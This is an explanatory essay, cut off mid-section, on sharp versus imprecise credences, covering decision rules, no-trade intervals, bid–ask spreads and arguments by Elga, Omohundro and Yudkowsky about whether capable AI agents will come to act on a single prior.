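# Whether capable AI agents would be driven toward sharp credences

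## Sharp and imprecise credences, and how each guides choice

A credence is an agent's degree of belief in a proposition, which the agent uses to make decisions under uncertainty. In standard Bayesian decision theory, credences are sharp, meaning that each is a single number between 0 and 1 and one probability function describes everything the agent believes. A second tradition, with followers in statistics, economics, engineering and philosophy, allows imprecise credences, which are described by a set of probability functions that may assign different probabilities to the same proposition. Writers disagree about whether capable AI agents would come under pressure to have sharp credences. Some expect exploitation, self-modification, competition and training to push such agents toward a single prior, the probability function an agent starts with before it takes in evidence. Others hold that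 imprecision is stable, and even useful, for an agent that is smaller than the world it has to model.

### From one number to a set of probability functions

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) imagines a stranger on the street who pulls three objects out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Let H be the proposition that the next object will also be toothpaste. Although Elga argues that credences should be sharp, he grants that the evidence does not seem to pick out 0.54, 0.18 or any other exact figure for an onlooker's credence in H, and that a credence spread over the range from 0.1 to 0.8 looks more natural.

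Suppose someone now offers the onlooker a bet that wins $15 if H is false and loses $10 if H is true. Assume each extra dollar is worth the same to the onlooker, so utility can be measured in dollars. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For a sharp agent, whose credence in H is a single number p, the bet has an expected utility of 15(1 − p) − 10p = 15 − 25p dollars, and refusing has an expected utility of zero. The agent therefore accepts if p is below 0.6, refuses if it is above, and is indifferent if it is exactly 0.6.

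An imprecise agent's beliefs are represented by a set of probability functions, called its credal set or, by some philosophers, its representor. It therefore has no single p to put into the formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold complete and exact opinions. The lowest probability any member gives H is its lower probability, here 0.1, and the highest is its upper probability, here 0.8. Each member's probabilities for H and its negation must sum to 1, so the negation has a lower probability of 0.2 and an upper probability of 0.9. When evidence arrives, each member updates by the ordinary rule of conditional probability, and the revised functions make up the new set.

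The two bounds leave out some of the information in the set. If a coin's bias is wholly unknown, the probabilities of "heads on the first toss" and "heads on both tosses" may each range from 0 to 1, yet every member of the set makes the first at least as probable as the second. The two intervals alone don't show this ordering, which an agent can rely on when choosing between bets.

Credal sets can arise from ordinary medical data. Quaeghebeur (2026), in the lecture course *Imprecise probability foundations*, gives an example with eight patients and a cheap blood test that cannot distinguish group A from group B. The test finds one patient with group AB, two with group O and five who are A or B. The effectiveness of two treatments depends on blood group. If all five unresolved patients are A, the first treatment has an average effectiveness of about 0.43 and the second about 0.49. If all five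 are B, the two figures are reversed. The data therefore support a set of blood-group frequencies, and which treatment is better varies across that set.

### Three rules for choosing with a set

The bet's expected value across the credal set for H ranges from $12.50, where p is 0.1, to −$5, where p is 0.8. Accepting is therefore better under some members of the set, and refusing is better under others. The agent needs a further rule to choose, and three rules recur in the literature.

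Maximality permits an option unless some alternative has higher expected utility under every member of the credal set. The bet has negative expected utility under the members above 0.6, but not under every member, so maximality permits both accepting and refusing it. The forum post *What are your cruxes for imprecise probabilities / decision rules?* presents maximality as one natural way to extend expected value maximisation to imprecise beliefs.

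E-admissibility, a rule due to the philosopher Isaac Levi, permits an option only if it is best under at least one member of the set. Accepting is best under a member at 0.3 and refusing is best under a member at 0.7, so the bet is again optional. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, notes that the two rules always permit the same options when there are only two to choose from.

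Under maximin expected utility, which statisticians call Γ-maximin, the agent chooses the option whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. The lowest expected value is −$5 for accepting and zero for refusing, so the agent refuses.

Separating all three rules requires a third option. The following example adapts one from Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues' *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* to H, with different numbers. The agent can choose a ticket that pays $10 if H is true, a ticket that pays $10 if H is false, or $4 in cash.

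| Option | Range of expected value | Maximality | E-admissibility | Maximin expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 if H is true | $1 to $8 | permitted | permitted | ruled out |
| $10 if H is false | $2 to $9 | permitted | permitted | ruled out |
| $4 in cash | $4 | permitted | ruled out | chosen |

Maximality permits the cash because neither ticket beats it under every member of the credal set: the first ticket is worth less than $4 when p is below 0.4, and the second when p is above 0.6. E-admissibility excludes the cash because at least one ticket is worth $5 or more at every value of p. Maximin picks the cash. Troffaes uses a similar example to make a fair complaint against maximality. An agent that tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket to take has an expected value of $5 whatever p is, so it does better than with the cash under every member. If the options include randomised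 choices like this one, and the credal set includes its boundary, maximality and E-admissibility agree again.

When the credal set shrinks to one function, all three rules reduce to maximising expected utility, as Schervish and colleagues point out. Under maximality and E-admissibility, shrinking the set to make beliefs more definite can remove permitted options but never add any. Maximin lacks this property and usually selects a single option even in complete ignorance. Maximality and E-admissibility don't determine which permitted option an agent should choose, so Levi's full theory adds further considerations, such as how bad an option could turn out to be. Without some such addition, an agent may accept a bet on one occasion and refuse it on the next with no change in its beliefs. Elga's argument for sharp credences, in which an agent is offered two bets in a row, starts from that freedom.

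### Uncertainty about a number, the lack of a number, and dislike of ambiguity

An agent may have a sharp credence and be unsure what it is. Its credence in H might be 0.45, but it might be able to report only "somewhere between 0.1 and 0.8" because its introspection is limited. Levi reserved the word "imprecise" for this condition and called beliefs that have no exact value "indeterminate". Later writers mostly use "imprecise" for both, which has caused much confusion. The dispute about capable agents is over indeterminate beliefs, since better introspection would remove the other kind of imprecision.

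A related state is uncertainty about which sharp credence one ought to have. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, argues that unspecific evidence calls for at most this uncertainty, and that the credences themselves can stay precise. This state guides choice differently from imprecise credences once the agent puts weights on the candidates. If it thinks 0.1 and 0.8 equally likely to be the right credence in H and acts on the average, it acts on 0.45. The bet is then worth $3.75, so taking it is required rather than optional.

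Having no sharp credence is a different condition, and one test for it is whether a person who leans neither way still does so after getting slightly more evidence for one side. Schoenfield (2012), in *Chilling out on epistemic rationality*, imagines a detective who is certain that either Smith or Jones committed a crime. Of 103 eyewitnesses, 68 name Smith, and the murder weapon was Smith's. But the footprints at the scene are Jones's, and a lie detector that is right 71 per cent of the time points to Jones. The detective is not more confident in either suspect's guilt than in the other's. The detective then learns that 69 witnesses, not 68, named Smith. This slightly strengthens the case against Smith, but the detective still does not lean either way.

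Sharp credences cannot produce this pattern. If neither of two numbers is greater than the other, they are equal, and any increase in one breaks the tie. For example, if your credence that an apparently fair coin will land heads is exactly one half, the slightest evidence of bias toward heads should make you more confident of heads than tails. With a credal set, Smith's guilt can start out more probable than Jones's under some members and less probable under others. The extra witness slightly raises the probability of Smith's guilt under every member, but the members can still differ over which suspect is more likely to be guilty. Schoenfield calls this insensitivity to mild evidential sweetening. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) discusses its counterpart in preferences.

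The bet on H shows the same pattern in dollars. If $1 is added to both outcomes, the bet wins $16 or loses $9. Its value now runs from $13.50 to −$4, and an agent that follows maximality may still refuse. Only a sweetener of more than $5 would oblige it to accept. A sharp agent with a credence of exactly 0.6 was indifferent before the change and would accept for one extra cent. The first agent's preferences violate completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them. Behaviourist-leaning economists have replied that an agent has to choose something, and that the choice reveals its preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the difference does appear in behaviour, because a small improvement settles an indifferent agent's choice but not an undecided agent's.

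The test can miss imprecise credences, however. An agent that has a credal set and follows maximin expected utility has complete preferences, because it ranks every option by its lowest expected value. With a sweetener of exactly $5, this agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing the bet on H, and one more cent gives it a strict preference. It therefore looks sharp when judged by its choices between bets and sweeteners. The test detects incomplete preferences, which imprecise beliefs produce only under some decision rules.

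Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known probabilities over otherwise similar bets with unknown ones. The standard example is Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn, which holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, and would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". An agent that maximises expected utility with sharp credences cannot have both preferences, because the first requires it to consider red more probable than blue and the second requires it to consider red less probable.

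Maximin expected utility accounts for the pattern. Suppose the credal set includes every possible mix of blue and yellow. A $1 bet on red is worth 33 cents, but a bet on blue may be worth nothing. A bet on "not red" is worth 67 cents, but a bet on "not blue" may be worth only 33. Under maximality, however, either bet in each pair is permissible, so an agent with the same credal set need not dislike ambiguity. Someone with sharp credences may also choose as Ellsberg's subjects did if they suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn, an explanation that the economists Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein have proposed. Carr argues more generally that such behaviour is evidence of imprecise credences only if we assume that agents with precise credences maximise expected utility.

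### Three senses in which an agent has sharp credences

The claim that capable agents will have sharp credences can mean at least three things. As a claim about internal beliefs, it means that whatever functions as belief in the agent's reasoning and choices assigns one probability to each proposition. As a claim about behaviour, it means that the agent's choices, taken together, are those of an expected utility maximiser with a single prior. As a claim about outputs, it means that the agent gives one number when asked for a probability.

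An agent can act as if its credences were sharp when they are not. Elga considers a "midpoint rule", on which an agent evaluates bets by the middle of its probability interval. An agent whose interval for H runs from 0.1 to 0.8 would then bet on H as if its credence were 0.45. But the midpoints for different propositions may not fit any single probability function. If an agent is wholly ignorant about which of three horses will win a race, its interval for each horse runs from 0 to 1, with a midpoint of 0.5. The three midpoints add up to 1.5, but the horses' probabilities of winning can add up to at most 1.

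The behavioural sense therefore concerns the whole pattern of an agent's choices. Any single decision about the bet on H fits some sharp credence: below 0.6 if the agent accepts, above 0.6 if it refuses. E-admissibility guarantees that each permitted choice, taken alone, is best according to some member of the credal set. But Levi did not require an agent to use the same member from one decision to the next, and if it switches, there may be no single prior that fits all its choices. Credences can also be defined without reference to betting. A writer who identifies credences with dispositions to bet will see little difference between the first two senses, while one who thinks of them as psychological states can hold that an agent's beliefs are imprecise even though its betting is perfectly regular. *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* (Wheeler) starts from betting. It describes a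 sharp credence as a single price at which the agent would either buy or sell a bet, and an imprecise credence as having two prices.

Outputs are the weakest evidence of the three. A forecasting program that can only answer with a single number will print one whatever its internal state. The philosopher Mark Kaplan made the same point about people, that someone who says 0.8 because the questioner insists on a figure does not gain a reason to choose 0.8 by doing so.

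Writers who disagree about whether capable agents become sharp often mean different things by "sharp". An argument from exploitation, if it succeeds, shows that an agent must choose as though it had one prior. Someone who holds that thin evidence calls for imprecise belief can accept that result without giving up the claim about belief. An argument from training on forecasts is primarily about outputs, and needs a further step to show anything about choices. For example, three systems could each report 0.45 as the probability of H and then be offered the same bet. The first has a credence of 0.45, maximises expected utility and accepts. The second has an imprecise credence from 0.1 to 0.8, reports the midpoint because it must give a single number, and refuses under maximin. The third has the same imprecise credence but follows maximality, and may accept or refuse.

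## How imprecise beliefs show up as gaps between buying and selling prices

We can learn more about an agent's credences by letting it buy or sell a bet at many prices than by making it a single offer. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if H is true, where H is again the proposition that the stranger's next object will be toothpaste. If the agent's credence in H is p, buying the ticket for x dollars has an expected value of p − x. Selling it for x dollars means receiving that money now and paying out $1 if H is true, which has an expected value of x − p. An agent with a sharp credence of 0.45 therefore expects to gain by buying at any price below $0.45 and by selling at any price above it.

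### Two prices for one ticket

The statistician Bruno de Finetti built his account of probability on prices like these. He assumed that someone who won't buy a bet at a given price must be willing to sell it at that price. Every bet then has one fair price, and the fair price of a $1 ticket on H is the agent's credence in H. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* credits C.A.B. Smith with questioning this assumption in 1961 and Peter Walley with building a full theory without it in 1991. In Walley's theory, the lower probability of H is the highest price at which the agent will surely buy the ticket, and the upper probability is the lowest price at which it will surely sell.

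An agent whose credences in H run from 0.1 to 0.8 will pay at most $0.10 for a ticket that pays $1 if H is true, and will sell that ticket for no less than $0.80. Selling it for $0.80 has the same payoffs as buying a $1 ticket on not-H for $0.20, so the agent's lowest selling price for H also fixes its highest buying price for not-H.

At a price in between, such as $0.45, buying and selling each have an expected value ranging from −$0.35 to $0.35. Wheeler points out that the agent is obliged neither to trade at such a price nor to abstain. Under maximality it may buy, sell or refuse, while under maximin expected utility it refuses. The gap is a no-trade interval, a range of prices at which the agent neither buys nor sells, only if the agent has some further reason to stay out.

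### Protection from sure loss, and its cost

Suppose the agent buys only at or below its lower probability and sells only at or above its upper probability. Each trade then has an expected value of at least zero under every member of the credal set. Expected values add, so the same is true of any collection of these trades. A collection that lost money in every state would have a negative expected value under every member, so no opponent can construct one from these trades.

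Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* illustrates a further condition that consistent prices have to meet, using a game-show contestant, Jack, who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays €10,000 for green, €5,000 for red and nothing for black. Another pays nothing for green, €5,000 for red and €9,000 for black. If Jack pays €5,000 for the first prize and €5,500 for the second, he has spent €10,500 to win at most €10,000. Cutting the second price to €4,000 removes the sure loss. But suppose Jack also refuses to sell the second prize for less than €6,000. Buying the first prize for €5,000, which he accepts, gains €5,000 on green, breaks even on red and loses €5,000 on black. Selling the second prize for €5,000 gives the same result on green and red but loses only €4,000 on black, so he has no good reason to refuse it.

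Walley calls prices with neither fault "coherent". Buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expected values over some set of probability functions. De Finetti's result for sharp credences has the same form, but it depends on his stronger assumption about selling. Prices reveal less about an imprecise agent than about a sharp one, because several credal sets can produce the same buying and selling prices, whereas a complete list of fair prices picks out one probability function.

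The protection also depends on the agent not trading at prices inside the gap. Maximality permits buying at $0.70, because some members of the set put H above 0.7, and it permits selling at $0.30. An agent that judged each trade separately and made both would lose $0.40 whatever was drawn from the bag.

An agent that abstains inside the gap can also miss a sure gain. Suppose a seller offers a ticket on H for $0.45 and a ticket on not-H for $0.45. Together they cost $0.90 and pay $1. If the agent considers them one at a time, it refuses both, because its buying prices are $0.10 for H and $0.20 for not-H. A sharp agent would buy at least one, since its credences in H and not-H add up to 1 and at least one of them must be above 0.45. Elga's two-bet argument uses a similar pair. Whether missing such gains eventually drives imprecise traders out of a market is a separate question.

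If the seller offers the two tickets only as a package, the same agent will pay up to $1 for it, even though its separate buying prices add up to only $0.30. The separate prices add up to less because the ticket on H is worth least when p is 0.1, the ticket on not-H is worth least when p is 0.8, and no member of the set has both values. In Ellsberg's urn, tickets on blue and on yellow may each be worth nothing to the agent, but the two together are worth 67 cents. If buying prices are coherent, the price of a package is always at least the sum of the prices of its parts, and for a sharp agent the two amounts are equal.

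### Two economic models of not trading

Economists have given two reasons why an agent with a credal set would not trade at prices inside the gap. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Truman Bewley proposed that preferences may be incomplete, so an agent may have no preference between buying and refusing. The title refers to Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people know the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they don't. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps its status quo unless it prefers an alternative. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia paper *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000), the alternative must be better under every probability distribution the agent considers. Without inertia, an agent with incomplete preferences could make a series of inconsistent decisions, such as buying at $0.70 and then selling at $0.30. Inertia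 rules this out because neither trade is better than doing nothing under every distribution in the set.

Dow and Werlang (1992), in *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, kept preferences complete and derived the gap from aversion to uncertainty. Their investor judges a purchase by the probabilities that give the asset its lowest expected value, and a short sale (selling an asset it does not own) by those that give the highest. As Chateauneuf and Ventura (2009) restate the theorem in *The no-trade interval of Dow and Werlang*, an investor whose initial wealth is certain buys when the price is below the lowest expected value, sells short when it is above the highest, and takes no position in between.

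Chateauneuf and Ventura illustrate the theorem with an example from the economists Mukerji and Tallon, in which an asset pays 1 in a bad state and 3 in a good one. The investor gives the bad state a weight of 0.3 and the good state 0.4, leaving 0.3 unassigned. The good state's probability can then be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, so the asset's expected value runs from 1.8 to 2.4, and the investor neither buys nor sells at prices between those two values. Under standard expected utility theory, there is only one such price. Dow and Werlang add in a 1988 working paper that greater aversion to uncertainty widens the range.

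Bewley's model and maximin expected utility both predict that an agent with no tickets and credences in H from 0.1 to 0.8 will refuse to trade at $0.45. Their predictions differ once the agent owns a ticket. If each agent owns a ticket on H and is offered $0.45 for it, Bewley's agent keeps the ticket, because selling is worse under every credence above 0.45. The maximin agent sells, because the ticket's expected value may be only $0.10 and the cash is certain. If each agent instead owns a ticket on not-H and is offered a ticket on H for $0.45, the maximin agent buys, because buying raises its worst expected value from $0.20 to a guaranteed $0.55. Bewley's agent still does nothing, because the purchase has a negative expected value under credences below 0.45.

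An agent with inertia therefore stays wherever it starts, while an uncertainty-averse agent moves toward certainty when it can. This is why the theorem specifies that the agent's starting wealth is certain.

### How a dealer with a sharp credence comes to quote two prices

A gap between buying and selling prices need not come from imprecise beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Jon Williamson has objected that someone may refuse every bet except at extremely favourable odds, and that we can learn nothing about their credences from this. Economists have analysed one reason for such caution in detail, which is that the person on the other side of the bet may know more.

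A dealer quotes a bid, the price at which it will buy, and an ask, the price at which it will sell. In the benchmark case set out by Lovo (2025) in *Auctions*, competing dealers are risk-neutral, share one probability distribution and face no better-informed traders. Competition then pushes both prices to the asset's expected value.

In *Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market*, Glosten and Milgrom (1985) model a dealer that is indifferent to risk, pays no transaction costs and makes zero expected profit. These assumptions favour a single price, but the dealer quotes two because some customers know more about the asset than it does. The ask is the dealer's estimate of the asset's value if the next customer buys, and the bid is its estimate if the next customer sells.

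Here is a simple case with the $1 ticket on H. The dealer has a sharp credence of 0.5. Of its customers, 20 per cent know whether H is true, and they buy if it is and sell if it isn't. The other 80 per cent buy or sell at random, with equal probability. If H is true, the chance that the next customer buys is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If H is false, it is 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the dealer's credence in H after a purchase is

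(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.6.

After a sale to the dealer it is 0.4. The dealer therefore asks $0.60 and bids $0.40.

The dealer exactly breaks even at these prices. Averaged over the two ways H could turn out, 100 customers include 10 informed buyers, who cost the dealer $0.40 each, and 40 uninformed buyers, who bring in $0.10 each on average. With a credence of 0.5, the spread equals the share of informed customers, so it would be $0.50 if half the customers were informed. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) describes the same relation in a model where the asset is worth either 0 or 1. The more informed traders there are, the wider the dealer must set its spread to break even. Glosten and Milgrom show that too many informed traders can stop trade altogether if uninformed customers can refuse a bad price.

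Anyone who saw only the quotes of $0.40 and $0.60 could take this dealer for an agent with imprecise credences from 0.4 to 0.6.

Morris (1997), in *Risk, Uncertainty and Hidden Information*, extends the explanation from dealers to ordinary bettors. In his example, two people with some private evidence consider a bet on whether a Republican will win a presidential election. The bet goes ahead only if both accept, so each must consider what the other's willingness implies. Without private evidence, people with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would bet at even odds. With it, they never bet at any price, because betting in this example requires one person's prior odds to be more than four times the other's. The result depends on the evidence varying smoothly. If the evidence can take only a few values, better odds can make a bettor less willing to accept, so a single buying price and a single selling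 price no longer describe when that person will bet.

Morris concludes that private information can explain much of what economists attribute to uncertainty aversion. If someone doesn't know the true probability of an event, suspecting that the other party knows more about it is enough to create a gap between their buying and selling prices. This seems right about most real markets, so a spread is weak evidence of imprecise beliefs.

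### Telling the explanations apart in an AI trader

Morris accepts that people might still show uncertainty aversion in settings with no strategic considerations, but he doubts that such settings matter economically. They are still useful for testing an AI trader. An experimenter can create one by having a computer draw a price at random, letting the trader buy, sell or decline at that price, and paying any winnings from a fixed fund. Nobody has chosen to take the other side, so the offer carries no information about H. The sharp dealer's two prices should then converge on $0.50. An agent that has credences from 0.4 to 0.6 and abstains inside the gap should still refuse to trade between $0.40 and $0.60. Drawing the price at random also removes the strategic reason, which Morris takes from the economist Edward Leamer, that traders who name their own prices have to bid low and ask high even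 when they are indifferent.

If the experimenter then makes 20 per cent of counterparties informed again, the sharp dealer goes back to quoting $0.40 and $0.60. A dealer that has a credal set running from 0.4 to 0.6, updates each member and quotes the extremes would bid about $0.31 and ask about $0.69. Both dealers now quote a gap, so the experimenter can tell them apart by whether a gap remains when the informed share is zero.

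The reverse check uses a coin that has been tossed and covered. Suppose the trader knows that the coin is fair, but 20 per cent of its counterparties have seen the result. The trader's credence about the coin is precise, so any gap between its buying and selling prices reflects only caution about informed counterparties.

A trader that has learned from real markets may suspect every offer, even after the experimenter explains that the price is random. Al-Najjar and Weinstein's explanation of Ellsberg's results relies on a similar habit in people. Because this suspicion can also keep buying and selling prices apart, a persistent gap is only moderate evidence of imprecise beliefs. If the gap closes, that is better evidence that the trader acts on one number, although the number could be the midpoint of an interval.

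Risk aversion can also produce a gap, but that gap becomes a smaller fraction of the ticket's value as the stakes shrink. A gap due to imprecise beliefs stays the same fraction whether the ticket pays $100 or one cent.

Asking for prices on packages of tickets would not distinguish a sharp dealer facing informed customers from an imprecise agent, because their prices show the same pattern. The sharp dealer would pay $0.40 for a ticket on H and $0.40 for a ticket on not-H, but $1 for the pair. The pair is certain to pay $1, so customers can't know anything that would make it worth less.

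Where no experiment is possible, trading records can help distinguish a sharp dealer from an imprecise trader. After selling one ticket at $0.60, the sharp dealer has a credence of 0.6, and it then offers to buy at $0.50 and sell at about $0.69. An imprecise trader that considers its customers uninformed has no reason to change its prices after a sale.

If a gap remains when the counterparty is uninformed, the experimenter can give the trader a ticket on H and find the lowest cash price at which the trader will sell it. With credences from 0.4 to 0.6, Bewley's agent will not sell for less than $0.60, while the maximin agent accepts anything above $0.40. A trader with a sharp credence of 0.5 asks for $0.50, the same price it would have paid for the ticket.

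## The case that capable agents become sharp

An agent that declines to trade at prices inside its no-trade interval can miss a sure gain, for example by turning down tickets on H and on not-H offered at $0.45 each. Elga uses a similar pair of offers to argue that perfectly rational agents have sharp credences. Writers on AI also predict that capable agents, or whoever builds them, will notice such missed gains and remove the cause. This prediction requires more premises than Elga's argument, and critics have attacked several of them.

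### Two bets that a sharp agent never refuses together

Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows in advance that it will be offered A and then, right after deciding, B. It learns nothing about H in between, and it values every dollar equally. Taking both bets means winning one and losing the other, for a sure gain of $5.

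If the agent's credence in H is p, A is worth 15 − 25p dollars and B is worth 25p − 10. A sharp agent refuses A only if p is at least 0.6 and refuses B only if p is at most 0.4, so it never refuses both. It may still take only one. With a credence of 0.7, for example, B alone is worth $7.50, which is better than the sure $5 from taking both.

Maximality and E-admissibility both allow an agent with credences from 0.1 to 0.8 to accept or refuse A when it considers A alone. The same is true of B, whose expected value runs from −$7.50 to $10. The agent may therefore refuse A, then refuse B, and get nothing, when accepting both would have earned it $5 whatever came out of the bag.

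Elga notes that a suitable pair of bets exists for any agent with an imprecise credence in some proposition H. If the agent's lower probability for H is l and its upper probability is u, a seller can ask slightly more than l for a $1 ticket on H and slightly more than 1 − u for a $1 ticket on not-H. The agent may refuse both tickets, even though together they cost less than the $1 they are certain to pay. The gain it misses is always smaller than u − l. An agent with credences from 0.1 to 0.8 can miss almost 70 cents per dollar at stake, but one with credences from 0.44 to 0.46 can miss less than two cents. Pressure to correct the fault should therefore weaken as the credal set narrows.

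The main premise is that refusing both bets is irrational. Elga gives no argument for this beyond asking readers to picture an agent that refuses both. Levi accepted that his own theory can permit refusing both. He thought that requiring an agent to use one probability function across decisions would make its judgments too rigid over time.

An agent with a single consistent credence can also refuse such bets out of ordinary caution about money. Soares, in *Knightian uncertainty*, describes refusing two of them separately but accepting them as a package, because losing the money would hurt more than winning it would help. Elga rules out this explanation by assuming that every dollar has the same value.

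### Elga's case against each decision rule

Elga argues that there is no acceptable rule for how an agent with imprecise credences should act. Permissive rules, such as maximality and E-admissibility, fail because they allow the agent to refuse both bets. Elga originally put maximin expected utility in the same group, because a maximin agent refuses both bets if it considers each one separately.

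Elga withdrew that charge in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), crediting Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. Suppose the maximin agent, when deciding on A, expects to follow the same rule when B is offered. If it has taken A, adding B replaces a worst expected value of −$5 with a sure $5, so it will take B. If it has refused A, the worst expected value of B is −$7.50, so it will refuse B. Taking A therefore leads to $5 and refusing A leads to nothing, so the agent takes both bets. Elga concedes that the argument fails against this rule, but adds that the rule sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information.

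Soares gives a different reason to reject maximin. Suppose a tennis match is over, and an agent's credal set for "Anabel won" runs from 0 to 1. A maximin agent will refuse a bet at a billion to one on either player, because under some member of the set that player has certainly lost. This looks absurd, but the agent can avoid it if it can let a coin pick the player and commit to the result, because the bet then has a hugely positive expected value under every member. Maximin therefore remains a serious option for an imprecise agent, and anyone arguing for sharpness has to address it by some means other than bets A and B.

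Strict rules derive exact betting odds from the credal set. Under the midpoint rule, for example, a $100 ticket on H is worth exactly $45. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of imprecise credences. If thin evidence can't justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45.

In the original paper, Elga also said that the midpoint rule makes an agent bet as a sharp agent would. He corrected this in the errata, citing a counterexample by the philosopher Sarah Moss, and concluded that the rule is even worse than he had claimed. In the three-horse race, an agent that applied the rule to each $1 ticket separately would pay 49 cents for a ticket on each horse, spending $1.47 to win back at most $1.

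Elga then considers three repairs that let earlier choices affect later ones. In the first, acting narrows the agent's beliefs. Refusing A removes every credence below 0.6, which leaves a range from 0.6 to 0.8. B is then worth at least $5, so the agent takes it. But this changes the agent's beliefs without any new evidence. Someone unsure about rain might reasonably wear either a poncho or a suede jacket. Under the narrowing rule, putting one on would make them confident of rain if they chose the poncho, or of dry weather if they chose the jacket.

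In the second repair, the agent keeps its beliefs but makes a plan when it acts: if it refuses A, it plans to accept B and then follows through. In the third, each refusal is permissible by itself but the sequence of two refusals is not. Elga uses one example against both. Sally cares only about money and has very imprecise credences about rain. In one situation she has refused A and now gets the offer of B. In another she gets only the offer of B. Taking B has the same monetary consequences in the two situations, and so does refusing it. Her beliefs about rain are also the same. Elga infers that rationality can't require her to take B in one situation and leave her free to refuse it in the other, as both repairs imply. (The last of the errata swaps the words "first" and "second" in one paragraph about Sally.)

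A defender of planning can answer that Sally has a reason to keep her plan. Elga replies that a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors, unless Sally dislikes breaking plans. Resolute choice theorists disagree, because people who keep their plans can do better by their own standards than people who don't. The Sally case depends on the principle that only consequences still open to the agent can affect what it should do now.

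These verdicts concern perfect rationality, so they have limited implications for real systems. Elga allows that his argument does not apply to theories of how non-ideal agents should act on imprecise credences. A designer who wants an AI to stop missing sure gains could also program it to keep its plans, whether or not philosophers think reason requires this. The narrowing rule would better support the case for sharpness, because an AI that followed it would discard part of its credal set whenever its choice was best under only some members, and could end up close to a single credence.

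### From a flaw in reasoning to a prediction about AI

The argument about AI can be set out in four premises:

1. An agent with imprecise credences sometimes forgoes a sure gain that a sharp agent would take.
2. A capable agent, or a process that shapes it, such as design, training or competition, detects this.
3. The agent or the process corrects it.
4. The correction ends with the agent acting on one prior.

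If all four are true, capable agents will act as though their credences were sharp. They don't need to share a prior. Elga points out that requiring sharp credences is compatible with letting two people with the same evidence adopt different ones.

The idea that capable systems find and correct their own faults comes largely from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Earlier theorems by von Neumann, Savage, Anscombe and Aumann start from axioms of rational preference, which an AI produced by a complicated process might not obey. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) therefore starts instead from "vulnerabilities", meaning anything in a system that uses up its resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. His example is a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper every day for a month. Evolution had not removed this weakness because the bird's ancestors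 never met shiny bumpers, but a self-improving AI could look for weaknesses in situations it had never encountered.

Omohundro (2009) makes the same contrast with markets in *AGI-08 Talk*, since market rivals put pressure only on the faults they currently exploit. He argues that a self-improving system would have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities, provided this didn't take too many resources, and in the limit would act on one utility function and one subjective probability distribution. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (2011) go further, describing full rationality as too resource-intensive for real systems.

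Omohundro's examples are circular preferences, which make an agent drive from city to city and back, and sets of bets that are certain to lose. An imprecise agent that trades only at prices outside its no-trade interval makes neither mistake. It fails to gain $5 when it refuses A and B, but it loses nothing it had. Omohundro's definition of exploitation requires a loss of resources, so it doesn't clearly cover this case.

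The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky uses a broader standard in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He criticises any "dominated strategy", meaning one that does strictly worse than some other available strategy, and this includes strategies that miss gains. In one of the essay's examples, someone gives three exhaustive outcomes probabilities that add up to 0.9, and so refuses to swap one apple for a guaranteed 1.1 apples. But an agent with a credal set would accept this swap, since the probabilities add up to 1 under every member of the set. It misses a guaranteed gain only when the parts of a good package are offered separately, as A and B are.

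The essay also gives the standard argument about a market-maker who buys and sells at a single price, though Yudkowsky expects newcomers to question the single price. Yudkowsky relies on the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem for the claim that an agent needs one set of probabilities at all, but admits to not knowing a simple demonstration of it. The theorem is roughly that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly worse than a rule that does. It comes closer than anything else in the essay to supporting premise 4, that correction ends in one prior.

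In Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, Yudkowsky argues that this correction comes from strong and general optimisation, which should remove any wasteful behaviour that people could easily predict. An agent with a jumble of shifting drives may notice that it is wasting money and change itself, or its programmers may notice and change it. He concludes only that people will be unable to point in advance to a specific inconsistency in the agent's behaviour. He gave a 75 per cent probability that any agent powerful enough to matter for human survival would have been optimised in this way. Exceptions might include a system that gets its power from running fixed algorithms on a huge scale and whose makers prevent it from improving itself.

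An agent that detects a flaw in itself won't necessarily correct it. As *AI prediction case study 5* points out, a theorem showing that an agent is exploitable doesn't directly imply that the agent will be driven to become an expected utility maximiser. In *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, the research group AI Impacts adds that these arguments apply only to agents whose choices could frustrate their own preferences. An AI that is indifferent to the $5 has no reason to change.

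### Whether advanced AI would avoid exploitation

In 2023 the philosopher Adam Bales examined the general argument that advanced AI will avoid being exploited and therefore act as if it maximises expected utility. Bales concluded that the argument fails as stated, for three reasons.

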